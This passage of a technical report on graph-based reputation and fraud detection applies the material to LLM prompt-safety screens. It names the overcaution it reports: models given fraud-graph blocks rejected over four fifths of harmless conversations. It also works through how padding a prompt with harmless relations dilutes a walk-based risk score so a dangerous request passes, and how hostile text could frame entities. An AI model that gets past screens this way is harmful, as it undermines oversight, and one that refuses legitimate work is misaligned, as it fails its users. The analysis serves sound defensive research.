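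In model C, members of the ring sometimes send good files. The damage was greatest when they did so half the time, with bad files making up 28% of all downloads. That is nearly three times the figure for model B, although the ring in model C made up only 27% of the network.

EigenTrust's tallies help explain why. Suppose an honest peer downloads two files from a colluder who sends good files half the time. The tally is 2 if both files are good, which has a one in four chance of happening. Otherwise the tally is zero or negative, and EigenTrust counts negative tallies as zero. The average is therefore 0.5 after two downloads and 0.75 after four, even though the colluder sends as many bad files as good ones on average.

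*EigenTrust++* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) repeated these simulations and tracked the scores through each round of the calculation. Under model C, the colluders' scores could rise from round to round, as trust from honest peers reached the ring and its members passed it on to each other. Colluders who sent good files 90% of the time ended up with higher scores than good peers.

Kamvar and colleagues argue that this strategy takes colluders a lot of effort. In one run, colluders who sent good files 30% of the time had to deliver 1,850 of them to get 5,000 bad ones downloaded. Colluders who send more bad files than good ones also eventually lose the ratings they earned from honest users, once those users' tallies turn negative.

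Under model D, the attackers avoid both problems by dividing the work. Some of them are spies, who send only good files but give all their trust to partners who send only bad ones. Nobody has a reason to rate a spy badly, so the spies can keep passing on trust indefinitely. To achieve 5,000 bad downloads, attackers with spies had to provide about 400 good uploads, while attackers under model C had to provide more than 1,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the group with spies had 40 members in a network of 103, while the group without them had 20 in a network of 73.

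An independent test was less favorable to EigenTrust. *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives* (Novotný and Zavoral, 2014) simulated 200 peers, 80 of them malicious, and counted bad transactions during the last hour of a simulated day. Spies caused 323 with EigenTrust and 297 with no trust system, so EigenTrust made things slightly worse. Kamvar and colleagues had found it better than no trust system in every configuration they tried. But the two studies nearly agree on how many good uploads the attackers had to provide per bad download, 0.08 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

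Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack, model F, that EigenTrust doesn't address. A malicious peer sends a virus once in every hundred downloads and the correct file the other 99 times, so its tally after a hundred downloads is 98. A good peer in their simulations makes honest mistakes 5% of the time and would average 90, so the virus sender looks more trustworthy. The researchers considered this tolerable because people mostly used these networks to trade music and video, which rarely carry viruses. That argument doesn't apply to a prompt screen, since one answer about making a weapon can do serious harm no matter how many harmless answers surround it.

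### Judging peers by whom they vouch for

Spies upload files honestly but lie about their partners. In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2007), Donato, Paniccia and colleagues used these lies to detect them, with methods adapted from web spam detection. Their simulated network had 100 good peers, who sent bad files 2% of the time, and 5 pre-trusted peers.

Donato and colleagues first tried following ratings backward from the pre-trusted peers. Under model D, attackers give no good ratings to honest peers, so a backward walk never reaches the attackers, and the network can set their trust to zero. But attackers can avoid this by rating some honest peers well. Donato and colleagues also tried Truncated PageRank, which ignores support from a node's nearest neighbors. It helped when there were few attackers but became unreliable as their number grew.

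Two other measures, badness and dishonesty, worked better. A peer's badness is the total of the bad ratings it has received, weighted by how much the network trusts each rater. Badness identifies the peers that send bad files, but not the spies. A peer's dishonesty is the total badness of the peers it has rated, so a spy's score rises with every bad peer it supports.

The table gives the share of bad downloads when attackers made up 25% of the network.

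| Attackers' strategy | EigenTrust alone | With badness and dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Ring that sends only bad files | 7% | 3% |
| Ring that sometimes sends good files | 11% | 3% |
| Spies | 39% | 3% |
| Spies, with partners who also rate honest peers well | 15% | 3% |
| Spies, with partners who rate others truthfully | 22% | 6% |

In the last two rows, attackers try to adapt to the new defenses. Rating honest peers well defeats the backward walk, but it gives away trust that the attackers could have kept for themselves. Truthful ratings were more effective against badness and dishonesty, raising the remaining bad downloads from 3% to 6%. When attackers made up 70% of the network, the figure was 12%. But against EigenTrust alone, these attackers would have done more damage by lying.

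Honest peers also have some badness because they make mistakes, so any cutoff penalizes some of them. When Donato and colleagues set the cutoff at the network's average, it caught many good peers whenever attackers were few. They kept these false positives below 3% by adjusting the cutoffs, but in a simulation where they knew who was honest. They left self-adjusting cutoffs for future work. A user's dishonesty is a sum over the peers they rate, so it can also build up in an active honest user. Someone who has rated 100 peers with a badness of 0.002 each has the same dishonesty, 0.2, as a spy who vouches for four peers with a badness of 0.05 each.

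Fan and colleagues' EigenTrust++ instead has each peer give more weight to ratings from peers who have dealt with the same third parties and rated them similarly. This reduced bad downloads under models C and D. Novotný and Zavoral designed an attack on this general type of defense. In their attack, spies also use services outside their group and rate them truthfully. They didn't test EigenTrust++, but the attack completely defeated PeerTrust, an earlier system that also weights ratings by the rater's credibility.

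### Why added links can't hide a dense block

Camouflage can make bad behavior a smaller share of what an account does, but it doesn't remove that behavior. A defense can therefore look for the worst part of a graph instead of judging each node by its average. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea to catch sellers of fake followers and reviews. Its graph links users to the accounts or products they endorse. To deliver what customers pay for, a seller's accounts must create many links to the same customers, and these links form an unusually dense block.

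FRAUDAR gives any set of nodes S a density

g(S) = f(S)/|S|

where |S| is the number of nodes in the set and f(S) is the total suspiciousness of those nodes and of the links between them. Links that leave the set don't count.

Suppose ten fake accounts each follow the same ten customers, and every link has a suspiciousness of 1. The block has 100 links and 20 nodes, so its density is 5. Each fake account then follows 100 celebrities as camouflage. The share of each account's links that go to customers drops from 100% to 9%, but the block's density is still 5 because none of the new links are inside it.

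FRAUDAR looks for the densest set of nodes by starting with the whole graph and repeatedly removing the node that contributes least to the suspiciousness of the remaining set. It then returns the densest set it encountered. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set is at least half as dense as the densest one possible.

They also make links to popular accounts count for less, since having a million followers doesn't by itself make a celebrity suspicious. A link to a customer with d followers has weight 1/log(d + 5). The fake accounts can't lower the weight of their links to customers by following celebrities, because that doesn't change the customers' follower counts. If the weight depended instead on how many accounts the follower follows, the 100 extra links in the example would cut the block's density by 43%.

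Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. They tested four cases: no camouflage, random links, links to popular products, and hijacked accounts with real histories. In all four, FRAUDAR's F1 score (the measure used earlier to compare WALKSAFE with DeepSeek-R1) was above 0.95 once each fake user reviewed about eight of the fraudulent products. SPOKEN, an older method, reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and each fake user reviewed more of the fraudulent products.

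The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 map of Twitter with 1.47 billion links. It found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts in which 68% of all possible links existed. The researchers checked samples by hand without knowing which accounts came from the block. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of a control group with similar follower counts. This is good evidence that the block was unusual, but not that every account in it was fraudulent.

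FRAUDAR is unlikely to detect a fraudulent block that is much less dense than the densest honest communities. Hooi and colleagues calculate that 50 fake accounts on TripAdvisor, reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products, could make fewer than 2% of the possible links without detection, which for 100 products is under two reviews per account.

Camouflage doesn't change a block's density, but it can also affect the search for a dense block. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) studies a faster method that searches only part of a large graph. For a fully connected block, the density this method guarantees falls as camouflage grows. With seven outside links for every inside link, the guaranteed density is about a quarter of what it is without camouflage, though the actual result may be better. The weaker guarantee matters less for a single prompt, whose graph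 is small enough to search completely.

### Camouflage against newer fraud detectors

Many current fraud detectors use message passing, as G-Guard does, so a fraudster with mostly honest neighbors starts to look honest. According to *L2IR* (2026), for two types of connection on Yelp, only about 7% of fraudsters' neighbors were also fraudsters. This mixing may not all be deliberate, because if fraudsters are rare, most of their neighbors will be honest anyway.

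Some detectors respond by cutting links between nodes that look different. *CAMERA* (2026) reports that such methods did well on data from Reddit but poorly on other data sets, including Instagram. One reason is that fraudsters disguise their text as well as their links, so a fraudster and an honest neighbor may look alike.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe fraudsters on WeChat Pay who build up ordinary transactions and commit fraud only occasionally, at random times, much like the virus sender in model F. By the researchers' measure, these fraudsters were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in a standard Amazon data set. Their detector, *GRAD* (unrelated to the agent monitor of the same name mentioned earlier), adds links between accounts that a trained model considers alike, so that weak signs of fraud can reinforce each other instead of being lost among honest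 neighbors. It outperformed earlier detectors on records of past behavior, but it was not tested against fraudsters who were adapting to it.

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add new accounts to a graph to make their existing fraudulent accounts look honest. Choosing the new accounts' features and links together made the attack more effective than earlier methods, which chose them one after the other.

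Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, tested whether a fraud detector would do better without the graph. They set a price for adding or deleting each type of link and gave every fraudster a budget. In 58 of 90 combinations of data set, detector and budget, a graph-based detector did worse under attack than a similar detector without a graph. On Yelp reviews, one detector ranked a random fraudulent review above a random honest one 96% of the time with the graph and 93.5% without it. Under one low-budget attack, the version with the graph fell to 44%, worse than guessing, while the version without it stayed at 93.5% because the attackers could change only links. The prices are assumptions, so these results don't show how often real fraudsters could afford such attacks.

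The damage was worst for nodes with few neighbors. When a detector averages over a node's neighbors, one added neighbor supplies 1/31 of the new average if the node already had 30, and all of it if the node had none. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore tested a rule that ignores a type of link for any node with too few links of that type. The rule helped with only 2 of the 17 types they examined. When they used a selection procedure to decide whether to use the graph, it ignored the graph 82% of the time.

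Most entities in a prompt are like those poorly connected nodes. They typically appear in one or two relations, so a single added statement can supply half or a third of the evidence about one.

### Diluting one dangerous relation

The following example applies this to risk scores. Suppose an entity is a hub with one relation at risk 0.8, and the user adds k harmless relations at risk 0.05. As in WALKSAFE, the walker chooses each relation in proportion to 1 − r, where r is its risk. Multiplying each relation's risk by the share of steps on which the walker crosses it, and adding up the results, gives

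walk risk = [0.8 × 0.2 + k × 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ [0.2 + k × 0.95]

With no harmless relations, this is 0.80. One harmless relation lowers it to 0.18, and nine lower it to 0.067.

The walk makes dilution easier than a plain average would, because the walker is more likely to cross a harmless relation than the dangerous one. It crosses the dangerous relation on 17% of its steps when there is one harmless relation and on about 2% when there are nine.

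The table compares the walk with four other ways to combine the same scores. Noisy-or treats each risk as an independent chance of harm and calculates the chance that at least one relation is harmful, which is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − r) values. The last column shows FRAUDAR's density for the densest set of entities, with each relation's risk used as its suspiciousness.

| Relations at the hub | Walk risk | Average | Maximum | Noisy-or | Highest density |
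|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| One at 0.8, one at 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.425 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| One at 0.8, nine at 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 32 at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.048 |

A prompt with one dangerous relation and nine harmless ones has almost the same walk risk as an entirely harmless prompt. A threshold between 0.05 and 0.067 could separate the two in this example, but it would no longer work if the scores of harmless relations varied slightly, as they do in practice.

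WALKSAFE's cleanup would still remove this particular relation despite the dilution. Pan and colleagues remove the relation with the highest walk score before they first check whether to stop, and the dangerous relation still has the highest score. But if the hub has two relations at 0.8, removing one leaves a risk of 0.80 without the harmless relations and 0.067 with nine of them. With a stopping point of 0.143, as in the earlier example of a shared collection, the cleanup continues in the first case and stops in the second, leaving a dangerous relation in place. This result comes from the formulas, under the same scaling assumptions as before, and nobody has tested whether dilution can fool a model trained on WALKSAFE's examples in this way.

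### Scores that harmless additions can't lower

Adding relations can lower the average and the walk risk, but never the maximum, noisy-or or the highest density, which are monotone. Hooi and colleagues similarly call a measure camouflage-resistant if added camouflage never lowers the density of a fraudulent block.

A monotone score never falls when relations are added. With such a score and a fixed threshold, padding a blocked prompt with harmless relations can't get it past the screen. This assumes that the extra text doesn't change which relations the screen extracts or how it scores them. Instead, the attacker has to reword the dangerous relation, split it up or leave part of it out.

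Like a plain sum, noisy-or can rate a long harmless prompt above a dangerous one. It gives 32 relations at 0.05 a score of 0.81, slightly more than a single relation at 0.8. A classifier may give every ordinary statement a score of about 0.05 only because its predictions are never fully certain. Noisy-or treats each of these scores as a separate chance of harm, so a long enough business letter eventually scores as high as instructions for making a bomb.

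Taking the maximum score avoids this buildup, but a single error can still block a harmless prompt. Suppose the classifier scores 1% of harmless relations above the threshold, and its errors are independent. The screen then wrongly blocks 10% of harmless prompts with ten relations and 39% of those with fifty. For the screen to wrongly block only 1% of the fifty-relation prompts, the classifier could misjudge no more than about one harmless relation in 5,000.

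Setting a higher threshold for longer prompts brings back dilution, because an attacker can raise the threshold by adding padding. If harmless additions must never get a blocked prompt through, a long prompt has to be blocked whenever any part of it would be blocked alone. Long prompts therefore trigger every false alarm that their parts would trigger alone, and no monotone formula can prevent this.

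A designer can still reduce false alarms, for example by ignoring all risks below a cutoff, such as 0.2, before combining the rest. The score remains monotone, and the 32 harmless relations no longer add to it. But an attacker may then be able to spread a dangerous request over many relations just below the cutoff. Ten relations with a risk of 0.19 each have a noisy-or score of 0.88 without the cutoff and zero with it.

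Another option is to average the three riskiest relations, counting missing ones as zero. This score is also monotone. A long prompt whose relations all have a risk of 0.05 scores 0.05, while a prompt with three relations at 0.6 scores 0.6. However, a prompt with a single relation at 0.8 scores 0.27, so the screen would need a separate rule for prompts with only one very dangerous relation.

Harmless relations produce a high density in FRAUDAR only when they connect the same entities in many ways, an advantage that Hooi and colleagues didn't need for their purposes. Suppose each harmless relation has a risk of 0.05. If the relations branch out from a hub, there is always one more entity than there are relations, so the density stays below 0.05 however long the prompt gets. If at most one relation joins any two entities, it takes 17 entities that are all connected to one another, with 136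 relations between them, to reach the 0.40 of the single dangerous relation. Few ordinary prompts are that tightly connected.

But users can exploit density too. Five relations at 0.8 around one entity have a density of 0.67. If the user gives that entity a different name in each relation, and the screen doesn't recognize the aliases, the highest density drops to 0.40, while the maximum stays at 0.8.

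FRAUDAR's lower weight for popular nodes would also be unsafe if the screen measured popularity within the prompt. On Twitter, a seller's accounts can follow anyone, but the seller can't easily make honest users follow a customer. But a prompt writer can add relations to any entity, including the dangerous one. Increasing that entity's relations from one to ten would cut the weight of the dangerous relation by about 34%. The screen would have to measure popularity in a library that users can't edit, or not use these weights.

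Monotone scoring also prevents legitimate context from lowering a prompt's risk score. A parent who asks which cleaning products never to mix may mention the same dangerous reaction as someone who wants to cause it. A careful reader would use the rest of the prompt to tell them apart. The restriction is partly deliberate, because an attacker can also claim to be a worried parent, and the screen would have to accept the explanation from both.

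The response to a false alarm therefore matters as much as the formula, and removing only the flagged relation, as WALKSAFE is meant to, does less harm than refusing the prompt. Removing every relation that scores above a fixed limit would also make dilution ineffective. Pan and colleagues' version with a fixed threshold did worse than the walk in their tests, but those tests didn't include padding designed to defeat the walk. A monotone score could also be used to first select which relations a stronger model should read in context. This second stage would not be monotone, so an attacker could try to influence it with harmless-looking text. But the model could consider what the added text means, whereas in an average any harmless statement counts as evidence of safety.

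### What camouflage costs

In file sharing, attackers who use camouflage have to provide something useful. Novotný and Zavoral measured how many honest transactions attackers performed for each bad one under EigenTrust and under BubbleTrust, their own system. The second column compares the number of bad transactions with the number the same strategy achieved without a trust system.

| System and strategy | Bad transactions, compared with no trust system | Honest transactions per bad one |
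|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust, occasional good behavior | 28% | 0.17 |
| EigenTrust, spies | 109% | 0.10 |
| EigenTrust, spies who also rate outsiders truthfully | 98% | 2.85 |
| BubbleTrust, spies | 7% | 1.96 |
| BubbleTrust, spies who also rate outsiders truthfully | 16% | 17.73 |

A defense can therefore succeed without stopping every attack. Under BubbleTrust, the more successful group of spies performed almost 18 honest transactions for every bad one. Novotný and Zavoral write that it hardly makes sense to call such a group malicious. Someone who wants to ruin the network would probably give up if each bad transaction required that many honest ones, though someone determined to spread a particular virus might not.

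Padding a prompt takes no comparable effort. Nine harmless statements of four words each add 36 words and lower the walk risk in the example from 0.80 to 0.067. The attacker doesn't need anyone else to accept these statements or have to provide a service to anyone. The padding may make the main model's answer slightly worse or increase the bill for a long prompt, but neither is much of a deterrent.

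Restricting the number of relations per prompt wouldn't make the attack much harder either, because one harmless relation already lowers the walk risk from 0.80 to 0.18. If the screen scored only the first twenty relations, the attacker could put the dangerous one after them. Scoring the twenty riskiest relations instead would prevent that, but harmless relations among those twenty could still dilute an average.

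Camouflage across many prompts takes more effort, because the attacker has to send the extra prompts and may have to pay for them. Like the virus sender in model F, a user could send 999 harmless prompts and one dangerous one. If the company judged accounts by their average risk, the dangerous prompt would barely change the result. Judging them by their single riskiest prompt would prevent this, but it would also flag many active honest users. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, someone who sends 2,000 harmless prompts a year has an 86% chance of triggering at least one. A company that suspended accounts after a single alarm would therefore suspend most of its busiest customers within a year.

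## Innocent nodes that inherit a bad score

The busy customers in the last example would lose their accounts because a screen misjudged their own prompts. A system that spreads risk through a graph can also penalize someone or something for being connected to a known danger. The connection may be accidental, or an attacker may have created it to frame an innocent node.

### How badness spreads

BadRank, mentioned at the start of the report, works like TrustRank in reverse, with a walker that starts from known bad pages and follows links backward. Kolda and Procopio (2009), in *Generalized BadRank with Graduated Trust*, note that nobody formally published the method. Their source for it is a web page that speculated about how Google detected spam. In the notation used earlier for PageRank, the formula is

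b(i) = c × [sum of b(j)/in(j)] + (1 − c)s(i)

Here b(i) is the badness of page i, the sum covers every page j that page i links to, and in(j) is the number of pages that link to j. The last term gives each known bad page an equal share of the walker's jumps and every other page zero. For example, if a spam page has a badness of 0.4 and four pages link to it, each receives 0.85 × 0.4/4, or 0.085. If only one page linked to it, that page would receive 0.34.

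Anti-TrustRank, from 2006, uses the same formula. Its designers tested it on 18.5 million British web pages, using 40 spam pages with high PageRank as seeds. They couldn't inspect millions of pages, so they counted a page as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino". By this measure, 0.28% of the pages were spam. They compared lists of the 10 to 100,000 pages that each method rated most suspicious. Anti-TrustRank's lists usually contained more spam than TrustRank's, and the spam it found had over six times as much PageRank on average. Tripling the number of seeds improved the results a lot. Whang (2020) also considers the choice of seeds the most important factor in the method's success.

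A later test was much less favorable to Anti-TrustRank. Fercoq (2012), in *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, measured how many innocent pages each method flags if it has to catch 80% of the spam in a 2007 British data set. Only 13% of the pages that Anti-TrustRank flagged were spam, so it flagged almost seven innocent pages for each spam page. Of the pages that TrustRank flagged, 30% were spam. The two tests don't necessarily conflict, because the pages at the top of Anti-TrustRank's list are mostly close to known spam, but catching 80% of all spam means going much farther down the list, where the evidence is weaker.

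Kolda and Procopio also found that BadRank was a poor detector by itself, because it can find only spam connected to its seeds. It was more useful when they added it to a classifier that already used 277 other measures. The chance that the classifier would rank a random spam site above a random normal one rose from 73.3% to between 74.3% and 75.0%, depending on the settings.

### Blame that lands on the wrong page

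Trusted sites such as search engines, which link to nearly everything, can link to spam for innocent reasons. In a ten-page example, Kolda and Procopio marked two pages as known spam, and each scored 0.195. A trusted site that linked to spam scored 0.189. Another page scored 0.161, about four-fifths of the score for known spam, because it linked to that trusted site and nothing else.

Kolda and Procopio deleted the trusted site's outgoing links before the calculation, because resetting its score to zero afterward wouldn't help the page that linked to it. With the links gone, no badness could pass through the trusted site, and the two scores fell to 0.001 and 0.003. But when they tried this on real data, trusting sites that people had labeled as normal, the classifier did slightly worse in all 24 comparisons, and they had no explanation for this.

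Marking one page as partly trusted can raise another page's score. In a five-page example, two pages linked to the same suspicious page, and each scored 0.143. When Kolda and Procopio marked one of them as mostly trustworthy, its score fell to 0.027, but the other page's score rose to 0.254, although nothing about that page had changed. BadRank's scores add up to a fixed total, so when one page's score falls, at least one other score must rise.

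Small technical choices can matter as much as trust. A walker that moves backward gets stuck at a dead end, which is a page with no incoming links. In the five-page example, letting the walker stay there until its next jump gave a dead-end page a score of 0.514, compared with 0.194 for the known spam page. Sending the walker back to the known spam page instead lowered the dead-end page's score to 0.143, compared with 0.346 for the spam page. Dead ends are common in a directed entity-relation graph because many entities appear in only one relation.

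### How far distrust should travel

Trusting a friend's friend a little makes sense, but it is less clear what to think of someone who is distrusted by a person you distrust. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two reasonable conclusions. You might decide that your enemy's enemy is your friend, or that someone whom even an unreliable person doesn't respect must be worse still. Under the first rule, a chain of ratings that leads back to its starting point can make a user distrust himself.

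Guha and colleagues tested this on Epinions, a review site whose users could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The data covered about 132,000 users and 841,000 ratings, 85% of them positive. The researchers hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the rest, using three approaches:

- Ignore distrust and spread only trust.
- Let trust travel many steps but distrust only one. If you trust Ann and she distrusts Bob, you become wary of Bob, but you ignore Bob's opinions of other people.
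- Let trust and distrust both travel many steps, as positive and negative numbers.

They then checked the predictions on 996 ratings, half of them positive and half negative, so always guessing "trust" would be wrong half the time. In the most accurate setup, predictions using one-step distrust were wrong 14.7% of the time. The other two approaches, ignoring distrust and spreading it without a limit, were both wrong 18.0% of the time.

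One-step distrust worked best in all nine setups where Guha and colleagues used only the final step of the calculation. When they added up the contributions of shorter and longer paths, the results were mixed, and ignoring distrust sometimes worked best. The study therefore supports limiting how far distrust spreads, but not always to one step. It also measured how well each approach predicted users' opinions, not how well it resisted a group that lies about someone.

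### Who creates the incriminating link

BadRank penalizes sites only for their outgoing links, which their owners normally control. *PageRank Explained*, an undated guide for website owners, says that Google's early policy was similar, in that a site could be harmed by linking to a penalized site but not by its incoming links.

Comment sections are an exception because strangers can post links in them. A rival can post a link to a spam page in a newspaper's comments, and BadRank will then give the newspaper a worse score. The hijacked links described earlier brought score to a link farm, but here the same kind of link harms the site that hosts it. Tagging comment links "nofollow" would solve this if BadRank ignored tagged links.

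If badness instead passes from a node to the nodes it links to, an attacker can frame an innocent node by linking to it. Bad ratings in a file-sharing network work this way, because users give them to each other. The badness measure that Donato and colleagues tested makes framing harder by giving less weight to ratings from distrusted peers. But an attacker who first earned trust could still frame others, and the researchers left to future work the problem of groups that conspire to discredit honest peers.

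### Hostile links on the web

Search engines have a reason to punish sites for their incoming links, because many spammers buy those links themselves. In April 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an algorithm that lowered the ranking of sites involved in link spam. Businesses could then try to hurt a competitor by buying spam links to its site. It is hard to know how often this worked, because owners who had bought the links themselves had a reason to blame someone else.

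That October, Google gave site owners a way to ask it to disregard particular incoming links, which it explained in *A new tool to disavow links* (2012). The tool was mainly for owners whom Google had notified of a penalty for "unnatural links". But the tool's description, which appears in The Next Web's *Google’s Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links* (2012), also mentions harm from "low-quality links you do not control". So incoming links could hurt a site after all, or at least Google thought owners might reasonably believe so.

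Google told owners to use the tool by downloading a list of their incoming links, picking out the bad ones and uploading those in a file. It warned them not to upload the whole list by mistake. The victim of an attack therefore had to separate the good links from bad ones that the attacker could buy in bulk.

When Google changed Penguin in September 2016, Gary Illyes of its search ranking team wrote that it now "devalues spam" instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. The announcement didn't quite say that Google ignores bad links, though people often describe the change that way. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* reports that Google, when asked for details, said only that the effects were narrower than a whole site but not necessarily limited to single pages. Still, if a spam link only loses its value, an attacker can't use it to frame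 a rival.

The same update shortened the wait for owners who had cleaned up their sites. Previously, their rankings couldn't recover until Google refreshed Penguin's data, and for a business that depends on search traffic, that wait could matter as much as the original penalty. After the update, Google refreshed the data continuously, and changes usually took effect soon after Google next visited the page.

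### Unwanted coins

Cryptocurrency payments are even better suited to framing, because anyone can send coins to a public wallet address and the recipient can't refuse them. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with it. Within a day, someone began using Tornado Cash to send 0.1 ether, worth less than $200, to the wallets of celebrities and well-known people in the industry. Sending people tiny unwanted payments is called dusting.

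Some online services screened wallets for connections to Tornado Cash. Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, blocked several wallets that had been sent small, unsolicited amounts from Tornado Cash, then restored their access. If a wallet holds 10 ether and receives 0.1 from Tornado Cash, about 1% of its contents are tainted. A rule based on that share would give the wallet a low risk score, but a rule that flags any direct payment from a sanctioned source would treat the victim like a regular Tornado Cash customer.

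In September 2022 the Treasury answered that its rules technically applied to dusting, so American recipients had to report the coins. But it said it wouldn't prioritize pursuing people for late reports if they had no other connection to sanctions. The recipients therefore had to rely on the Treasury's restraint. In November 2024 a federal appeals court decided that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The court reasoned that nobody owned or could change the software at the core of Tornado Cash, so it wasn't property that the government could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

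### Ordinary words with dangerous neighbors

A company can run BadRank on an entity-relation graph. HPE's *Bad Rank* documents a ready-made version for graphs of triples, which scores every node by its nearness to known bad ones. But following links backward doesn't protect an entity the way it protects a web page, because a page's owner chooses its links, while anyone can write a relation involving an entity. For example, "bombers buy fertilizer" and "fertilizer attracts bombers" link the same two entities in opposite directions.

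In a graph built from a single prompt, users can normally incriminate only themselves. But prompts often include text that the user didn't write, such as an email or a web page to summarize. Someone could add a few sentences about explosives to an email so that the recipient's AI system refuses to process it. This would resemble dusting, because the recipient can't choose what arrives. The example is an inference from how such screens work rather than a reported attack.

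A shared graph that learns from many users' prompts gives attackers more opportunities. Suppose a screen gives each entity a risk score based on all its relations in that graph, and uses the score whenever the entity comes up. An attacker could then submit prompts that connect a competitor's product, a small town or a religious group with known dangers. The table shows what happens when the attacker adds relations with a risk of 0.9 to an entity whose ordinary relations all have a risk of 0.05. The walk risk uses the same formula as the earlier dilution example.

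| Ordinary relations | Hostile relations | Walk risk | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The ranking of the methods is the opposite of the one for dilution. The maximum jumps to 0.90 after a single hostile relation, while the walk risk barely changes. Adding relations can never lower the maximum, so the victim's friends can't repair the damage by adding harmless ones. Under the average and the walk, obscure entities are also easier to frame than famous ones, because they have fewer ordinary relations to offset the hostile ones.

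The earlier idea of counting a relation only after five accounts submit it would help only a little, since five fake accounts cost 10 to 50 cents at the prices given earlier.

### Framing without an attacker

The same thing can happen by accident, because people ask about dangerous things in ordinary language. Household chemicals appear in questions about poison, and a minority group's name appears next to words about violence in questions about attacks on its members. A score that spreads from "attack" to its neighbors will mark the target as well as the attacker unless the method accounts for how each is related to the attack.

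The way a company collects its prompts can make this much worse. Suppose fertilizer appears in 1% of dangerous prompts and 0.2% of harmless ones, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Among real prompts that mention fertilizer, only about 0.5% are dangerous. But developers often train safety systems on collections with a much higher share of dangerous prompts than normal traffic, so that there are enough to learn from. If half the prompts in the collection are dangerous, 83% of those that mention fertilizer are dangerous. A screen that used 83% as fertilizer's risk score would greatly overstate the risk of harmless prompts, including many from gardeners.

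A curated graph, such as KG-DF's fixed library, prevents users from framing an innocent entity as dangerous, provided that nobody manages to insert false triples. But an innocent entity can still look dangerous by accident. A careful editor would have good reason to include the true statement that fertilizer can be an ingredient in explosives. If the library had many entries about dangers and few about gardening, it would give a misleading picture of fertilizer even if every entry were correct.

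### Measuring over-refusal

KG-DF's false alarm rate of 3% to 8% comes from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench, from 2024, is a larger benchmark of the same kind, with 80,000 prompts. Both are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. Their prompts are also fixed, so they can reveal framing only if a prompt mentions the victim and someone reruns the benchmark after the graph has changed.

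*Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (May 2026) provides more direct evidence about graphs. In its test conversations, a scammer becomes more demanding over several messages, and after each one a language model has to reject the request, ask a question or comply. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and a commercial one, GPT-5.4-mini, with the text alone and with two kinds of added graph information.

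A graph neural network estimates a risk score from a graph of the senders, organizations, requests and other details in the conversation. The model receives the score in a short block of structured data, next to fields that describe the request and the organization. The static version of the network ignores time, while the temporal version also tracks how the risk changes from message to message.

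The table gives results for prewritten conversations, with 80 tests in each condition. The harmless conversations were routine messages based on the same roles and backgrounds as the fraud cases.

| Information given to the model | Fraud rejected at the first message | Fraud attempts that got compliance | Harmless conversations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 77.5% | 7.5% | 36% |
| Text and static graph | 92.5% | 0% | 89% |
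| Text and temporal graph | 95% | 0% | 84% |

With either graph, the system would be useless to a bank because it rejects more than four out of five harmless conversations. The graph did well only on the fraud cases. A scammer who rewrote each message in response to the model's last decision made little difference, and the model with the temporal graph still rejected 95% of fraud attempts at the first message.

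### Refusals caused by the graph block

The researchers don't attribute these refusals to the neural network. In one set of tests, its temporal version gave fraud cases an average risk of 0.80 and harmless ones 0.07. They therefore examined how Qwen used the scores, with two sets of 160 cases. They first swapped scores among the fraud cases, so that each case had another's score. This had almost no effect on how early Qwen rejected fraud, but because all the swapped scores were high, the test couldn't show how Qwen would react to a low one.

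They then gave harmless conversations the high scores of fraud cases. In the first set, Qwen rejected 34% of harmless prewritten conversations without a graph, 87.5% with the temporal graph and its correct low scores, and 98% with the false high scores. Most of the increase therefore occurred even when the scores in the graph block correctly indicated little risk.

In the paper's figures, the mere presence of the block accounted for 52% to 99% of the added refusals, with an average of 79%. The paper describes this share as roughly three quarters in every comparison. The share was lowest when the model received a single message with a static graph, where the false scores raised refusals from about 69% to 90%. So the score itself also mattered, but mostly when it was high.

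"Mere presence" may also be too strong, because the block contained more than a score. It also included an instruction to prefer rejection if the graph indicated fraud, and a list of evidence that the model could cite. Some of that evidence depended on the graph, such as "sender reuse", which was listed if the organization or the sender's role had appeared more than once in the training cases. Those cases came from a fraud benchmark, so genuine messages from a bank that scammers often impersonate could get a suspicious-sounding label. A test with an empty or neutral block would show how much of the effect came from such details. The researchers also ran the score-swapping tests only on Qwen, a very small model by current standards, and a stronger model might use low scores more sensibly.

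The paper proposes four remedies, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Show the graph block only if the risk score is above a threshold.
2. Explain in the prompt that a low score means the network found no sign of escalation.
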